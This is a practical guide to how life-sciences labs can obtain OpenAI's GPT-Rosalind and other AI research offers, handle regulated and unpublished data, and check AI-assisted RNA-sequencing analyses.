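The models are least reliable at weighing a compound's properties against one another, which chemists must do to choose the right compound. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the points for molecular structure but only about half of those for selecting compounds and for predicting numerical properties. In one task, models had to predict how three related compounds would behave against PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. In the original experiments, one compound blocked PRMT5 in cells at a lower concentration, while another entered cells more easily and broke down more slowly in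 a test with liver enzymes.

The models worked without tools, feedback or new experiments, so they might do better with a good setup in Codex. But they may have seen some of the published papers during training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI says the results do not show whether a model can discover drugs or improve decisions in a laboratory.

General models can now also design proteins, which researchers usually do with programs trained on biological data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reports laboratory evidence that designs from the company's general models bound to five different targets. One experiment involved small proteins intended to attach to a target, and another involved new amino acid sequences for given three-dimensional shapes. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.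 Binding is only an early step toward a useful drug or research tool.

This work does not compare the general models with GPT-Rosalind, but it means a lab interested in protein design can start with a general model backed by laboratory results, without waiting for approval.

Tests by outside groups suggest that general models still need close supervision in drug research. In LatchBio's June paper, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology*, accuracy ranged from 27% on screening compounds and choosing the most promising to 55% on analyzing responses to drugs. Most failures came from poor scientific judgment, such as misreading an assay's output or relying on expectations from the literature when the data contradicted them. These results predate the GPT-6 models, so current error rates are probably lower.

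The tools around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Scale Labs worked with Phylo on DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 early drug-discovery tasks that require agents to find and use patents, papers and database records. Scale AI reported that some agents gained as much as 17 points from changing their setup alone. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench was 10.4 points. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but a lab that uses a general model without suitable tools could probably improve its results considerably by adding them. Jiao told Buntz that the workflows in OpenAI's life-sciences plugins "will run well with GPT-5.5". In the same interview, Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead, said users could expect better and more consistent results with GPT-Rosalind.

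GPT-Rosalind-5.5 clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on translation, questions it could answer from text, and troubleshooting lab protocols. In genomics it mainly saved tokens, and in medicinal chemistry and construct design it improved little on GPT-5.5. None of the June results shows that it outperforms GPT-6.2 Astra on any kind of task. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is the more natural competitor to the current general models because it has a newer base model.

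Before applying, a PI can test a general GPT-6 model on 20 questions from the lab's recent work. The test will show whether the model refuses legitimate questions and whether the group can catch its mistakes. If it answers nearly everything well, GPT-Rosalind is unlikely to change much about how the lab works. Twenty questions are too few to rank two similar models reliably, because a lead as large as GPT-Rosalind's on LifeSciBench would come to only two questions, which luck could easily reverse.

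## Choosing among the ways to get access

A lab at a U.S. university can apply for the Academic Plan if the university has no OpenAI Enterprise agreement. If it has one, OpenAI directs the lab to request GPT-Rosalind through that agreement. The PI or a designated lab lead applies for the whole group, so a postdoc who wants the model needs the PI's agreement first.

The plan is for life-sciences research, according to OpenAI's announcement. A neuroscience or plant biology lab clearly fits, while a chemistry or computer science lab would benefit from explaining its biological question. The detailed eligibility and verification requirements are in the plan's application instructions, which are worth reading before a PI collects documents.

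The options are less clear at universities that have ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for higher education. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether an Edu contract counts as an Enterprise agreement. It describes the Academic Plan as separate from Edu, which suggests that an Edu subscription does not disqualify a lab. But its setup instructions for GPT-Rosalind also cover Edu workspaces, so some of these universities can apparently offer the model themselves. A PI at a university with Edu should ask its ChatGPT administrator before applying.

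### Getting GPT-Rosalind through an institution

A university's Enterprise agreement does not automatically give its biologists access to GPT-Rosalind. The university still needs OpenAI's approval for the model, and one of its verified owners or administrators must accept the terms and acknowledge the prices. Approval may cover only certain workspaces, and a university email address does not give people in other departments access.

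WashU IT, the computing department at Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would give researchers access to GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, with sign-in instructions and guidance on responsible use. Labs there do not have to set up or manage their own.

Access through the university also allows two things that the Academic Plan does not. OpenAI can separately approve the university for the GPT-Rosalind API, and Enterprise customers can get a business associate agreement for patient records. But the lab then depends on a central office, which may be slow to apply or unwilling to pay for the model.

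Organizations outside the academic scheme can apply directly through the institutional request. Since September, OpenAI has accepted eligible organizations worldwide. Each organization needs an Enterprise or Business agreement. The person who applies must have authority to represent the organization but need not administer its workspace. OpenAI reviews the intended research and decides which tier the organization qualifies for. Approved customers pay the published prices, and OpenAI gives no fixed end date for their access.

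A small group can get a Business agreement. IT Brief Australia reported in June that there was also an OpenAI-managed workspace, but the current help page does not mention it. An organization with neither kind of agreement should therefore ask OpenAI's sales team whether that workspace is still available before buying anything.

OpenAI also has a separate form with similar conditions, *Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a biological purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI does not name this form in its GPT-Rosalind instructions, so the link there is the safer place to start.

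### Rosalind Biodefense

Of these routes, only the Rosalind Biodefense Program provides free use of the GPT-Rosalind API. OpenAI invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams to apply, as well as small and medium-sized companies. Their projects must help defend people against biological threats or otherwise serve public health. OpenAI's examples include epidemiological modeling, biosurveillance (watching for signs of an outbreak) and the development of medical countermeasures such as vaccines.

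The program is half of a larger effort OpenAI launched in May. R&D World reported that one track sponsors developers of defensive tools and gives them launch support, while the other gives government partners access for work such as outbreak planning and diagnostics. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, is combining GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers and simulations to design and evaluate countermeasures.

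OpenAI's application form does not limit the developer program to the United States. The software vendor Bind (2026) described the program as open globally, but a team outside the United States should confirm this with OpenAI before spending weeks on a proposal.

In its proposal, a team has to explain the problem, why AI would help, what it will build and how it will recognize success. OpenAI also asks for a budget showing what the team could do with different amounts of funding. It gives priority to projects with a clear plan to share their results for public benefit, which may put off a company that wants to keep its software proprietary. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and does not give detailed feedback on those it rejects, though a team can submit a revised version. OpenAI does not state on the form how long the free access lasts.

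### Free or cheap general models

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers gives individual scientists free access to OpenAI's general models. In the pilot OpenAI announced in July, an approved researcher could invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. A lottery assigned the 10,000 seats, for which there were up to 65,000 people. If every applicant wanted five seats, one for themselves and four for collaborators, each applicant's chance was about 15%.

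The July rules also favored researchers who share their work early. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a letter to its faculty, said applicants needed a paper from the past three years on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, which host papers before journal publication. This requirement excluded biologists who published only in journals.

In November, OpenAI expanded the program to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide. It added 50,000 grants and began awarding them first-come, first-served instead of by lottery, with applications opening on 23 November. Each grant now covers three people, so the new round could reach 150,000. A PI should check whether any grants remain before planning around one.

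OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives the current rules. Research faculty and postdocs in supported countries can apply if they have published in an eligible field in the past three years. Eligible fields include biology, chemistry, computer science and engineering. A successful applicant gets three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months and can now invite collaborators from other academic institutions. All three seats expire on the same day, so someone who joins in month ten gets only two months. OpenAI does not train its models on the data by default, but it may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine that information with public data.

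The program is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support outside research. That total also includes NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and work with the U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which brings AI to researchers at national laboratories and universities. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement how much of the money would be cash and how much would be free use of its products. The distinction matters to universities because they cannot pay students with free subscriptions, which also cost OpenAI less than their list price.

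For a group that mainly needs sequencing workflows and database connections, Rosalind Workbench and the Life Sciences Research plugin may be enough with a general model and a ChatGPT account that supports them.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, makes a similar offer to whole labs with its general model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a PI at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute can get 1 to 25 seats for 12 months. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month each. Every seat includes Claude Code, an agent for programming, and Claude Science, a workspace for research. Anthropic advertises the plan worldwide, but the lab must be in a region where Claude is available on these terms.

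Anthropic's plan also includes monthly API credits of $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat, up to $500 for the whole group. Five Premium seats therefore cost $75 a month and include $500 in credits. A lab that wants to call a general model from its own software would struggle to find a cheaper way.

The free year has conditions. Anthropic's terms of 27 August 2026 limit these prices to an initial 10,000 scientists, so later applicants may have to pay more. A lab must enter a payment method, and the plan renews automatically at the current price unless someone cancels it. Anthropic may also end the discount after 90 days without activity, so a field ecology group that spends the summer away from its computers could lose it.

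| Route | Who can apply | What they get | How long | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Academic Plan | U.S. university labs without an Enterprise agreement at their university | Up to 30 free seats with GPT-Rosalind | 12 months | No API |
| University's Enterprise agreement | Labs at universities that have one | GPT-Rosalind, plus the API with separate approval | Depends on the contract | The university must get approval and accept the prices |
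| Institutional request | Organizations worldwide with an Enterprise or Business agreement | GPT-Rosalind, plus the API with separate approval | No end date published | Full price |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller commercial teams | Free use of the GPT-Rosalind API | Not stated on the form | Defensive and public-health projects only |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Published faculty and postdocs in supported countries | Three free Plus seats | Up to 12 months | General models only |
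| Workbench and the plugin | Anyone with a suitable ChatGPT account | Research tools with a general model | No end date published | No GPT-Rosalind; Workbench is in preview |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | PIs at universities and nonprofit research institutes | 1 to 25 Claude seats, free or $15 a month | 12 months | General models only |

### Four labs and their best routes

A hypothetical twelve-person genomics lab studies how gene activity changes in damaged heart muscle, at a U.S. university that has no agreement with OpenAI. The lab meets the basic conditions for the Academic Plan, and its work depends on the kind of data analysis the plan's tools support. The plan would cover all twelve members. The PI should apply, particularly if general models have been refusing the group's questions.

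The lab can start working with Claude before OpenAI decides, since Anthropic reviews most applications within seven business days. Twelve free Standard seats would bring $240 a month in API credits, which would partly make up for the Academic Plan's lack of API access, although the lab could spend them only on Claude. Anthropic does not let labs combine this offer with other discounts on Claude, but the lab could still use ChatGPT. With both accounts, it could compare how GPT-Rosalind and Claude analyze the same dataset.

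ChatGPT for Academic Researchers suits this lab less well, because one grant covers only a quarter of its members. If a PI and three postdocs all qualified, their four grants could in principle cover everyone, but the lab would then have four separate workspaces. One grant makes more sense for a group where only two or three people analyze data.

A second genomics lab does the same work at a university with an Enterprise agreement. This lab cannot use the Academic Plan, so the PI should ask the university's ChatGPT administrator whether GPT-Rosalind is available or an application is already in progress. If neither is true, the PI can describe a specific project to the administrator and estimate its cost. The three-month RNA-sequencing project described earlier would use about $190 of GPT-5.5 Rosalind, which is little enough that the lab could offer to pay for it from a grant.

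This lab may end up worse off than the first one. If the university decides that GPT-Rosalind is too expensive or too much trouble to administer, its Enterprise agreement still keeps the lab out of the free plan. The PI can ask OpenAI's account team about an exception, but should not count on one. Meanwhile, the lab can use Workbench with the university's general models.

A lab may also be able to use Anthropic's plan, which is separate from any agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic tells researchers to check first whether their campus has a Claude agreement. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*, a guide for its PIs, estimates that a ten-person group would save about $2,400 a year. But it warns that people who already use the engineering school's Claude account would have to switch between two workspaces, neither of which shows the other's files and chats.

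The third group is a nonprofit epidemiology team that wants software to read outbreak reports every night, extract the case counts and update a forecast. The team doesn't qualify for the Academic Plan because it isn't a university lab, and the plan wouldn't give it API access anyway. The Biodefense Program is the natural choice, because OpenAI mentions epidemiological modeling. A team that forecasts influenza fits well, though one that studies diabetes would have a harder time presenting its work as biodefense.

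Free API use could save this team about $7,300 a year if it processes 1,000 reports a night, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At the API prices for GPT-5.5 Rosalind, each night would cost $15 for input and $5 for output. If OpenAI rejected the proposal, the team could request paid API access as an institution. OpenAI allows that access only for internal research tools, so the team could not build a public website where visitors question the model. Publishing the resulting forecasts would not give the public access to the model, but the team should still describe its plans in the application and get a clear answer.

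The team may not need GPT-Rosalind for most of this work. Finding a date, a place and a number of cases in a report takes careful reading but little advanced biology, so a cheaper general model can probably do it. The team could test this before writing a proposal by running 200 old reports through a general model and comparing the results with counts made by hand. If the team qualifies for Anthropic's plan, the included credits could pay for the test. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program also awards API credits, which expire after a year, but its areas of interest include AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, so an ordinary disease-forecasting project may be a poor fit.

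The last group is an eight-person structural biology lab at a European university. It determines the shapes of membrane proteins and looks for mutations that make them stable enough to study. The lab is not eligible for the Academic Plan, but the university can submit an institutional request, or the lab can ask OpenAI whether it may apply under its own Business agreement. At U.S. prices, eight Business seats cost $1,920 a year, and four projects like the RNA-sequencing example would add about $760 for GPT-5.5 Rosalind. The lab should ask which version Business customers can use before it pays, because OpenAI's rate card limits version 5.5 to certain Enterprise plans.

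The group would do better to start with the free offers. If its country is supported, it could apply for three Plus seats from OpenAI, and it could get eight Claude seats from Anthropic. Workbench has viewers for protein structures, and OpenAI's general models have already produced protein designs that worked in binding tests. Paying for GPT-Rosalind would make sense if these models kept refusing legitimate questions or did clearly worse on the group's proteins.

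Researchers in such a group could fairly complain that the Academic Plan excludes them because of where they work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, it said that the benefits of advanced AI should not be concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs." Yet a small European lab has to pay for GPT-Rosalind on commercial terms, while a well-funded lab in Boston may get it free. OpenAI's help page does not explain the restriction. Difficulty in verifying foreign academics cannot be the whole reason, since OpenAI already verifies them for its general-model program. A verification mistake does matter more, however, with a model that answers advanced biology questions.

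OpenAI may widen the plan later. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind only in the United States, and by September it had opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers started at selected institutions, including the École normale supérieure in France, and opened much more widely four months later. But OpenAI gives no date on its help page for extending the Academic Plan, so a lab abroad should budget for the commercial price or plan its work around general models.

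## Applying, setting up the workspace and deciding which data to use

Before applying, the PI should ask whether anyone else in the lab, such as a co-investigator or lab manager, has already applied. OpenAI asks applicants to check an existing application before sending another. The PI should also confirm with the university's IT office that the university has no Enterprise agreement, because having one would put the lab on the institutional route.

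### Preparing the application

The Academic Plan has its own application and verification instructions, but the institutional form is still a useful guide to what OpenAI's reviewers care about. The research preview version of OpenAI's *Request access* required an organization to have a clear way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The organization also had to promptly withdraw access from people who no longer needed it.

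A lab of twelve can address the same points on one page. The PI takes responsibility for safety, the university's research integrity office handles misconduct reports, and a short list gives each member's role and reason for using the model. The page should also name the person who removes members from the workspace when they leave, since students may rotate through every few months.

The description of intended use should be specific enough for a biologist outside the lab to understand the work, so "biology research" is too vague. The heart-muscle lab described earlier could write that it uses public RNA-sequencing data to compare gene activity in damaged and healthy mouse hearts and choose genes for further experiments. Work with pathogens or toxins needs more detail, including any biosafety review.

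Institutional applicants had to certify that their answers were accurate after "due inquiry and reasonable diligence", and a PI should take the same care. The IT office should answer any questions about the university's security systems. At many universities, only certain officials may accept a supplier's terms, so the PI should ask the contracts office who may click "accept". This is easier to sort out before applying than after OpenAI has approved the lab.

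### From verification to the first prompt

Once the application is in, the academic procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The PI or lab lead verifies their identity and university affiliation through the process in the application.
2. After OpenAI approves the lab, the PI or another authorized person accepts the terms and completes any remaining setup steps.
3. The PI waits for confirmation that activation is complete.
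4. The PI invites members to the approved workspace.
5. The PI turns on GPT-Rosalind for the members who need it, using the access controls for Academic Plan labs.
6. Each member signs in to Codex with that workspace, opens Plugins and installs the Life Sciences Research plugin.
7. The member starts a new thread and selects the approved GPT-Rosalind model in the model picker.

OpenAI required a government ID check from institutional applicants during the preview, so a PI should have an official ID and proof of a university post ready. If the verification link expires or the process keeps starting over, the PI should contact OpenAI Support with the exact message and the approximate time. The PI should submit identity documents only through the verification process, not in a support message.

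OpenAI gives no review time on its help page, so a lab can't count on having access before a grant deadline. OpenAI also doesn't state there whether the 12 free months start at approval or at activation. A PI whose group is about to leave for a long field season should ask OpenAI about this before finishing the setup.

Inviting people can cost money in an ordinary Business workspace. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* explains that when an administrator approves a request to join and no seat is free, the approval can add a paid one. A setting that lets people join automatically can do the same. On an annual plan with 300 days left, one extra Standard seat would cost:

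$240 × 300 ÷ 365 ≈ $197

The lab would have to keep that seat until the end of the annual term. Until the PI knows whether this applies to sponsored seats, it is safest to turn off automatic joining and count the free seats before approving anyone.

OpenAI tells Academic Plan labs not to use the custom-role procedure for turning on the model, though labs can easily follow it by mistake. The procedure is for Enterprise and Edu workspaces that use custom roles, where an owner creates a group for approved users and assigns it a role. In Enterprise, the owner leaves the Rosalind control off for ordinary members and turns it on for that role. A person with several roles gets the model if any one of them allows it. Enterprise workspaces also have a two-week preview for administrators, during which GPT-6 Rosalind Research stays off unless an administrator enables it. A PI on the Academic Plan who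 can't find "Custom roles" in the settings needn't worry, but one who can't find the lab's own access controls should contact support.

In ChatGPT, members should also open Skills, check that the research skills are there and turn on the ones they need before starting a new chat. GPT-6 Rosalind Research does not appear in the Chat tab, so labs with access have to use it in Codex or ChatGPT Work.

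Before inviting the whole group, the PI can test the setup with one student, without using lab data. The student might select GPT-Rosalind in Codex and ask for the known structures of a well-studied protein, with links to the database records. If the model appears in the picker and the links work, the model and the plugin are ready.

### When the model does not appear

A good first step is to find out whether anyone in the lab can select GPT-Rosalind. If nobody can, the problem is probably with the approval or activation. If only one person can't, the problem is more likely to be with that person's account or permissions.

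| What happens | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has approved the lab, but nobody can select the model | Activation is incomplete | Any unfinished step in the application, such as accepting the terms |
| One member sees only personal chats or another group's projects | Wrong workspace | The workspace switcher and the email address used to sign in |
| A member is in the right workspace but has only general models | No permission for GPT-Rosalind | The PI's access controls and the member's seat |
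| Database searches work in Codex, but the picker has only general models | The plugin works without GPT-Rosalind | The member's model permission; reinstalling the plugin won't help |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research appears in Codex but not in Chat | Normal behavior | Nothing; use Codex or Work |
| Version 5.5 is available, but the GPT-6 version appears nowhere | The lab may have only Discovery approval | The tier and models in the approval notice |

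Members are most likely to overlook that GPT-Rosalind is missing when the plugin is working. A student could spend a week collecting protein records in Codex and get sensible answers without realizing that a general model wrote them. The records might be fine, but a paper that credited GPT-Rosalind would be wrong. Members can avoid this by checking the model's name whenever they start a new thread.

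If these checks do not help, the PI can send OpenAI Support the workspace ID, the application status, the exact error, the time and time zone, and what the lab has tried. A screenshot also helps, but someone should first make sure it shows no patient data or unpublished results.

### What OpenAI keeps

The PI should decide which data the lab may use before inviting anyone, because a new member can upload a file within a minute of joining.

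OpenAI stores data from Business workspaces but does not train its models on it by default. Under its usual Business policy, chats stay in a member's history until someone deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer.

That exception applied in May 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against the company. The order covered ChatGPT Team but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI renamed Team to Business that August, according to its *ChatGPT Business*, an index of help articles. Until the duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, a research group on that plan could not rely on deletion to remove its data.

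When a Business subscription lapses, members lose access, but OpenAI says that deactivating the workspace does not by itself erase its contents. A lab that wants its files gone at the end of the sponsored year should delete them while it can still sign in.

OpenAI encrypts Business data in storage and in transit. The Academic Plan does not automatically include Zero Data Retention or OpenAI's Enhanced Privacy and Regulated Workspaces. The PI should read the academic offer's data-handling information before accepting the terms.

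Data can also leave the lab without anyone uploading a file. Codex can work on files that stay on the lab's own storage, but the model runs on OpenAI's servers. If Codex prints the first ten rows of a patient table to check the column names, those rows go to OpenAI.

The Life Sciences Research plugin can also send information to other organizations. According to WashU IT, the plugin's skills connect to databases such as UniProt, which covers proteins, and ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules. When a member asks for proteins similar to a new sequence, the search may send that sequence to an outside service. This is harmless for a published mouse gene but could be a serious mistake for an engineered protein the lab hopes to patent.

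### Five kinds of lab data

Two sets of US rules settle many of the difficult cases about which data to use. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, governs patient records held by most hospitals and clinics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets conditions on the human genomic data it shares.

| Data | What decides | Use in an Academic Plan workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The dataset's terms | Usually yes |
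| Unpublished results | University policy and agreements with collaborators | Yes, if both allow it |
| Patient records | HIPAA, participants' consent and ethics approval | Only after proper de-identification, and if the consent allows it |
| Controlled-access human genomic data | NIH's data use agreement | No, unless the approved request covers this service |
| Material under contract or intended for a patent | The contract, or advice from the technology transfer office | Only with permission |

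Most public data are straightforward to use. The Gene Expression Omnibus, a US government archive of gene-activity data, does not itself restrict how people use its datasets, although the scientists who submitted them may hold rights. Some other free databases require registration or forbid users from sharing files, so the lab should read the terms before connecting Codex to a downloaded copy.

No general federal rule stops a lab from putting its own unpublished results into ChatGPT. The university is more likely to be the obstacle, because it often owns the data and may allow sensitive research only in tools it has reviewed. A university's approval of its own ChatGPT workspace doesn't necessarily cover a separate one set up by a PI. WashU IT's page for its own OpenAI service, for example, has sections on secure use and restrictions. The PI should ask the university which category the lab's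 results fall into and whether that category may go into a separate Business workspace. The PI should also check with collaborators, particularly if the unpublished figures are mostly theirs.

Other people's unpublished work needs more care. Since 2023, NIH has prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. A PI on a review panel therefore can't ask GPT-Rosalind to find the weak points in a competitor's proposal, even in a private chat. Many journals have similar rules for manuscripts under review.

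A lab that HIPAA covers generally needs the business associate agreement described earlier to use identifiable patient records. It should assume that the Academic Plan doesn't include one unless OpenAI confirms in writing that it does. A promise not to train on the records would not replace the agreement.

Properly de-identified records fall outside HIPAA. A lab can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full dates and most details of location, as long as it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Doctors' notes are especially difficult to de-identify because a description such as "the town's only female firefighter" can identify a patient without naming her. A limited data set, which may keep dates and some location details,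 still counts as protected health information.

Even when HIPAA allows a lab to send de-identified records to OpenAI, doing so might violate a consent form that promised participants their data would stay within the university. The ethics board that approved the study can say whether the lab needs an amendment.

Controlled-access genomic data are the clearest case for caution. NIH shares many human datasets only with researchers who submit a request and agree to its terms. They may use the data only for the approved project and may not pass them to people or organizations outside the request. They must also describe any use of an outside cloud service in the request. Since January 2025, NIH has required new and renewing users to keep the data on systems, including those of outside providers, that meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171. A lab should therefore not upload the data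 to an Academic Plan workspace or let Codex read them unless the university and NIH have approved that specific use.

In a March 2025 notice, NOT-OD-25-081, NIH warned that a generative AI model trained on controlled-access data may later reveal some of the data. Researchers may not share such a model outside the approved project or keep it after the project closes. The notice mainly concerns groups that train models, and the Academic Plan doesn't involve training. The older ban on passing data to outsiders matters more to someone typing a patient's genetic variants into a chat. Later in 2025, NIH sought public comment on a longer-term policy, so a PI should check the current terms for each dataset with the university official who signed the request. Other archives have their own terms, and permission from one doesn't carry over to another.

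If material is under contract, the PI has to read the contract to see who can receive it. A drug company may let a lab share confidential compound data only with "employees who need to know", which excludes OpenAI. Agreements covering donated samples or shared datasets often contain similar limits. The university's contracts office can ask the other party for permission, and a request that names the service, the data and the purpose is easier to approve than a general request to use AI.

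In the United States, an inventor generally has one year after publicly disclosing an invention to file a patent application, but many other countries allow no such delay. A private chat with a supplier that must keep it confidential is unlikely to count as public disclosure, but a public link to that chat might. The simplest precaution is to let the technology transfer office file first. US law recognizes only people as inventors, so the lab should also record which ideas its members contributed and when.

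### A lab with both mouse and human data

Suppose the twelve-person heart lab has RNA-sequencing data from 24 mice, downloaded from a public archive, and controlled-access RNA data from 180 human donors, obtained through NIH. Only four lab members are on the approved request for the human data. The lab wants to find out whether genes that respond to heart damage in mice respond the same way in people.

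The PI starts by separating the files. The mouse data go into a folder that Codex may read. The human data stay on the university's secure research system, where nobody installs Codex. Keeping both datasets on one laptop would be risky because a student might give Codex access to the wrong one. Eight members of the lab are also not allowed to see the human data.

A student then works with GPT-Rosalind on the mouse data. Codex writes a script that checks the samples, compares damaged and healthy tissue, and ranks the genes by how strongly they respond. Everyone in the lab can take part and see the results.

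The script won't run on the human data without changes. Human and mouse genes often have different names, and the human table has extra columns for age, sex and diagnosis. The student asks Codex to make a fake table, with invented donors and random values, instead of showing it the real one. Codex then adapts the script until it runs on the fake table.

One of the four approved members reads the finished script, copies it to the secure system and runs it there. If the script fails, the member should not paste the error message into ChatGPT, because error messages sometimes include the row of data that caused the problem. The member can instead reproduce the error with fake data and ask ChatGPT about that error.

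For 20,000 genes, the human table contains 3.6 million measurements, which all stay on the secure system. The script produces a much smaller table with one row per gene, showing the average difference between damaged and healthy hearts and how certain the result is. NIH generally allows researchers to publish aggregate results like these, but some studies restrict their publication. The approved member checks the terms and confirms that no row describes a single donor or a very small group. If the results pass, the lab can give them to GPT-Rosalind and ask which genes respond in both species and what earlier papers found about those genes.

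Keeping the human data away from the model takes perhaps a day longer than letting Codex work on everything. It also means GPT-Rosalind can't look at an odd cluster of donors and suggest that they came from a different hospital, so one of the approved members has to notice that. If the project depends on the model exploring the human data directly, the PI should ask the university about an institutional deployment and a new or amended request to NIH, and expect this to take months.

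## Running an analysis and checking the result

Once a lab has an approved workspace and data it is allowed to use there, a researcher can point Codex to the files and ask a question. The model plans the analysis, the plugins search public databases, and Codex runs the code on the stored files. OpenAI says that in Workbench's sequencing workflows, the researcher checks the inputs, approves the analysis plan, follows the run and inspects the outputs.

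Mistakes are easiest to catch in the analysis plan. If the plan compares the wrong groups, the researcher can correct it in one sentence, but the same mistake may be hard to notice in a finished figure.

OpenAI publishes the instructions behind its sequencing plugin as skill files. Tessl, a site that lists skill files, has a copy of one called *ngs-analysis-router*. Under its instructions, Codex should first inspect the available files and then ask only for what is missing, such as the species. With human data, it should ask whether the lab permits cloud uploads before suggesting a cloud service. It should install software only if the user agrees. A language model can fail to follow such instructions, so researchers should still watch for skipped steps.

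The Life Sciences Research plugin has similar instructions for literature and database questions. One gene can have several names (CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1), so under OpenAI's *research-router-skill* the model first works out which gene each name refers to. It then picks the smallest useful set of searches and combines the evidence. For choosing between candidate genes, OpenAI suggests scoring genetic, clinical, literature and gene-expression evidence separately and saving the original database responses, so the lab can see what a high score is based on.

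### The three sequencing workflows

The first workflow checks FASTQ files, which contain sequenced fragments, called reads, and a quality score for every base. A score of 30 means a one in 1,000 chance that the base is wrong.

FASTQ quality control shows whether the sequencing itself worked. In the standard procedure that Nextflow's *Part 1* teaches, a program called FastQC measures the quality of the raw reads. A second program trims off adapters, the short artificial pieces of DNA that sequencing requires. Later, MultiQC combines the reports for all samples into one.

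The bulk workflow turns reads into a table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. OpenAI's *Validate bulk RNA-seq inputs* stops after producing this table and a quality report, so the lab can look for problems before comparing groups. A separate step, differential expression analysis, tests whether each gene's expression differs significantly between groups given the variation within each group, as nf-core's *RNAseq Analysis* explains.

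Single-cell sequencing marks the RNA from each cell with a barcode, so the table can have thousands of cells where a bulk table has six samples. The workflow filters out poor-quality cells, labels cell types and draws a UMAP, a map that places cells with similar gene activity close together.

### From six mice to a gene list

Suppose the heart lab gives a drug to three mice and an inactive solution, called the vehicle, to three others. It then sequences RNA from all six hearts to measure the activity of about 20,000 genes. The experiment and its results are invented.

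**Arranging the samples.** The lab can process all six hearts on one day, which keeps conditions the same, or process one drug and one vehicle mouse on each of three days, which is easier for a small team. Either design works, and this lab chooses three days. If it processed the drug group on Monday and the vehicle group on Tuesday, any difference between the groups could come from the day instead of the drug, and no software could separate the two afterward. Another of OpenAI's skill files, *Bulk RNA-seq Differential Expression*, instructs Codex to mark such a comparison as not tested.

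Trimming adapters helps reads match the right gene, but trimming too aggressively leaves some reads so short that they match several genes. Too little trimming usually shows up in the quality report as leftover adapter, and too much shows up as many very short reads. In OpenAI's example, FastQC flags an unusual mix of bases, and the team has to decide whether its sample preparation explains the pattern. Preparation often causes this pattern at the start of RNA reads, so discarding a sample because of this warning alone would be a mistake.

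To count the reads from each gene, Codex can run Salmon alone or combine it with STAR. Salmon compares reads with known RNA sequences and runs on a modest computer. STAR places reads on the whole genome, which takes much more memory but lets a researcher inspect the reads at a suspicious gene. Salmon is enough for counting well-known mouse genes. With either method, the genome and the list of gene positions must come from the same release, or some genes may be missing from the table of counts. If the reference is from the wrong species, the share of reads that match it, called the mapping rate, is usually low.

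The lab also has to set the strandedness, meaning whether the reads record which DNA strand the RNA came from. The preparation kit's manual lists the correct setting, but someone may have copied the lab's setting from an old sample sheet. Salmon can infer strandedness from the reads, and under Tessl's *ngs-bulk-rnaseq-counts-qc*, Codex should flag any mismatch with the lab's setting. If the lab chooses the opposite strand, counts for most genes drop sharply.

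Before testing any genes, the lab should draw a principal component analysis (PCA) plot, which puts samples with similar gene activity near each other. Suppose one vehicle mouse lands among the drug mice. Dropping it would leave only two vehicle mice, too few for a good estimate of how much they vary. But if someone swapped its label with a drug mouse's, leaving the labels uncorrected would put one mouse from each group in the other and shrink every average difference by two-thirds. The lab should check the tubes and notebooks, then decide how to handle the mouse before seeing which choice gives the longer gene list.

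**Choosing the test.** DESeq2, edgeR and limma-voom are established R packages for this comparison. OpenAI's skill file recommends DESeq2 or edgeR for most count tables, and limma-voom when it suits the study design or the lab's usual practice. All three are defensible here, as long as the lab doesn't run them all and report the one that finds the most genes.

The plugin's automatic choice of method needs checking. It normally uses DESeq2 for whole-number counts but a limma-based method for tables with fractions. Salmon can produce fractions because it divides ambiguous reads between RNAs, so a lab that expects DESeq2 may get the limma-based method instead. If someone supplies an already normalized table, the run may continue with only a warning.

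The design formula lists what the test should account for. `~ treatment` includes only the drug, while `~ day + treatment` also accounts for differences between processing days. Adding the day reduces the degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about random variation) from four to two. But this lab paired its mice by day, so it should normally include the day. Leaving it out when the days differ can hide real drug effects in noise.

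R also orders group names alphabetically unless the script sets another order. If the groups are named "drug" and "vehicle", the drug group becomes the baseline, and every gene the drug activated appears to be suppressed. Checking a gene already known to respond to the drug would reveal the reversal.

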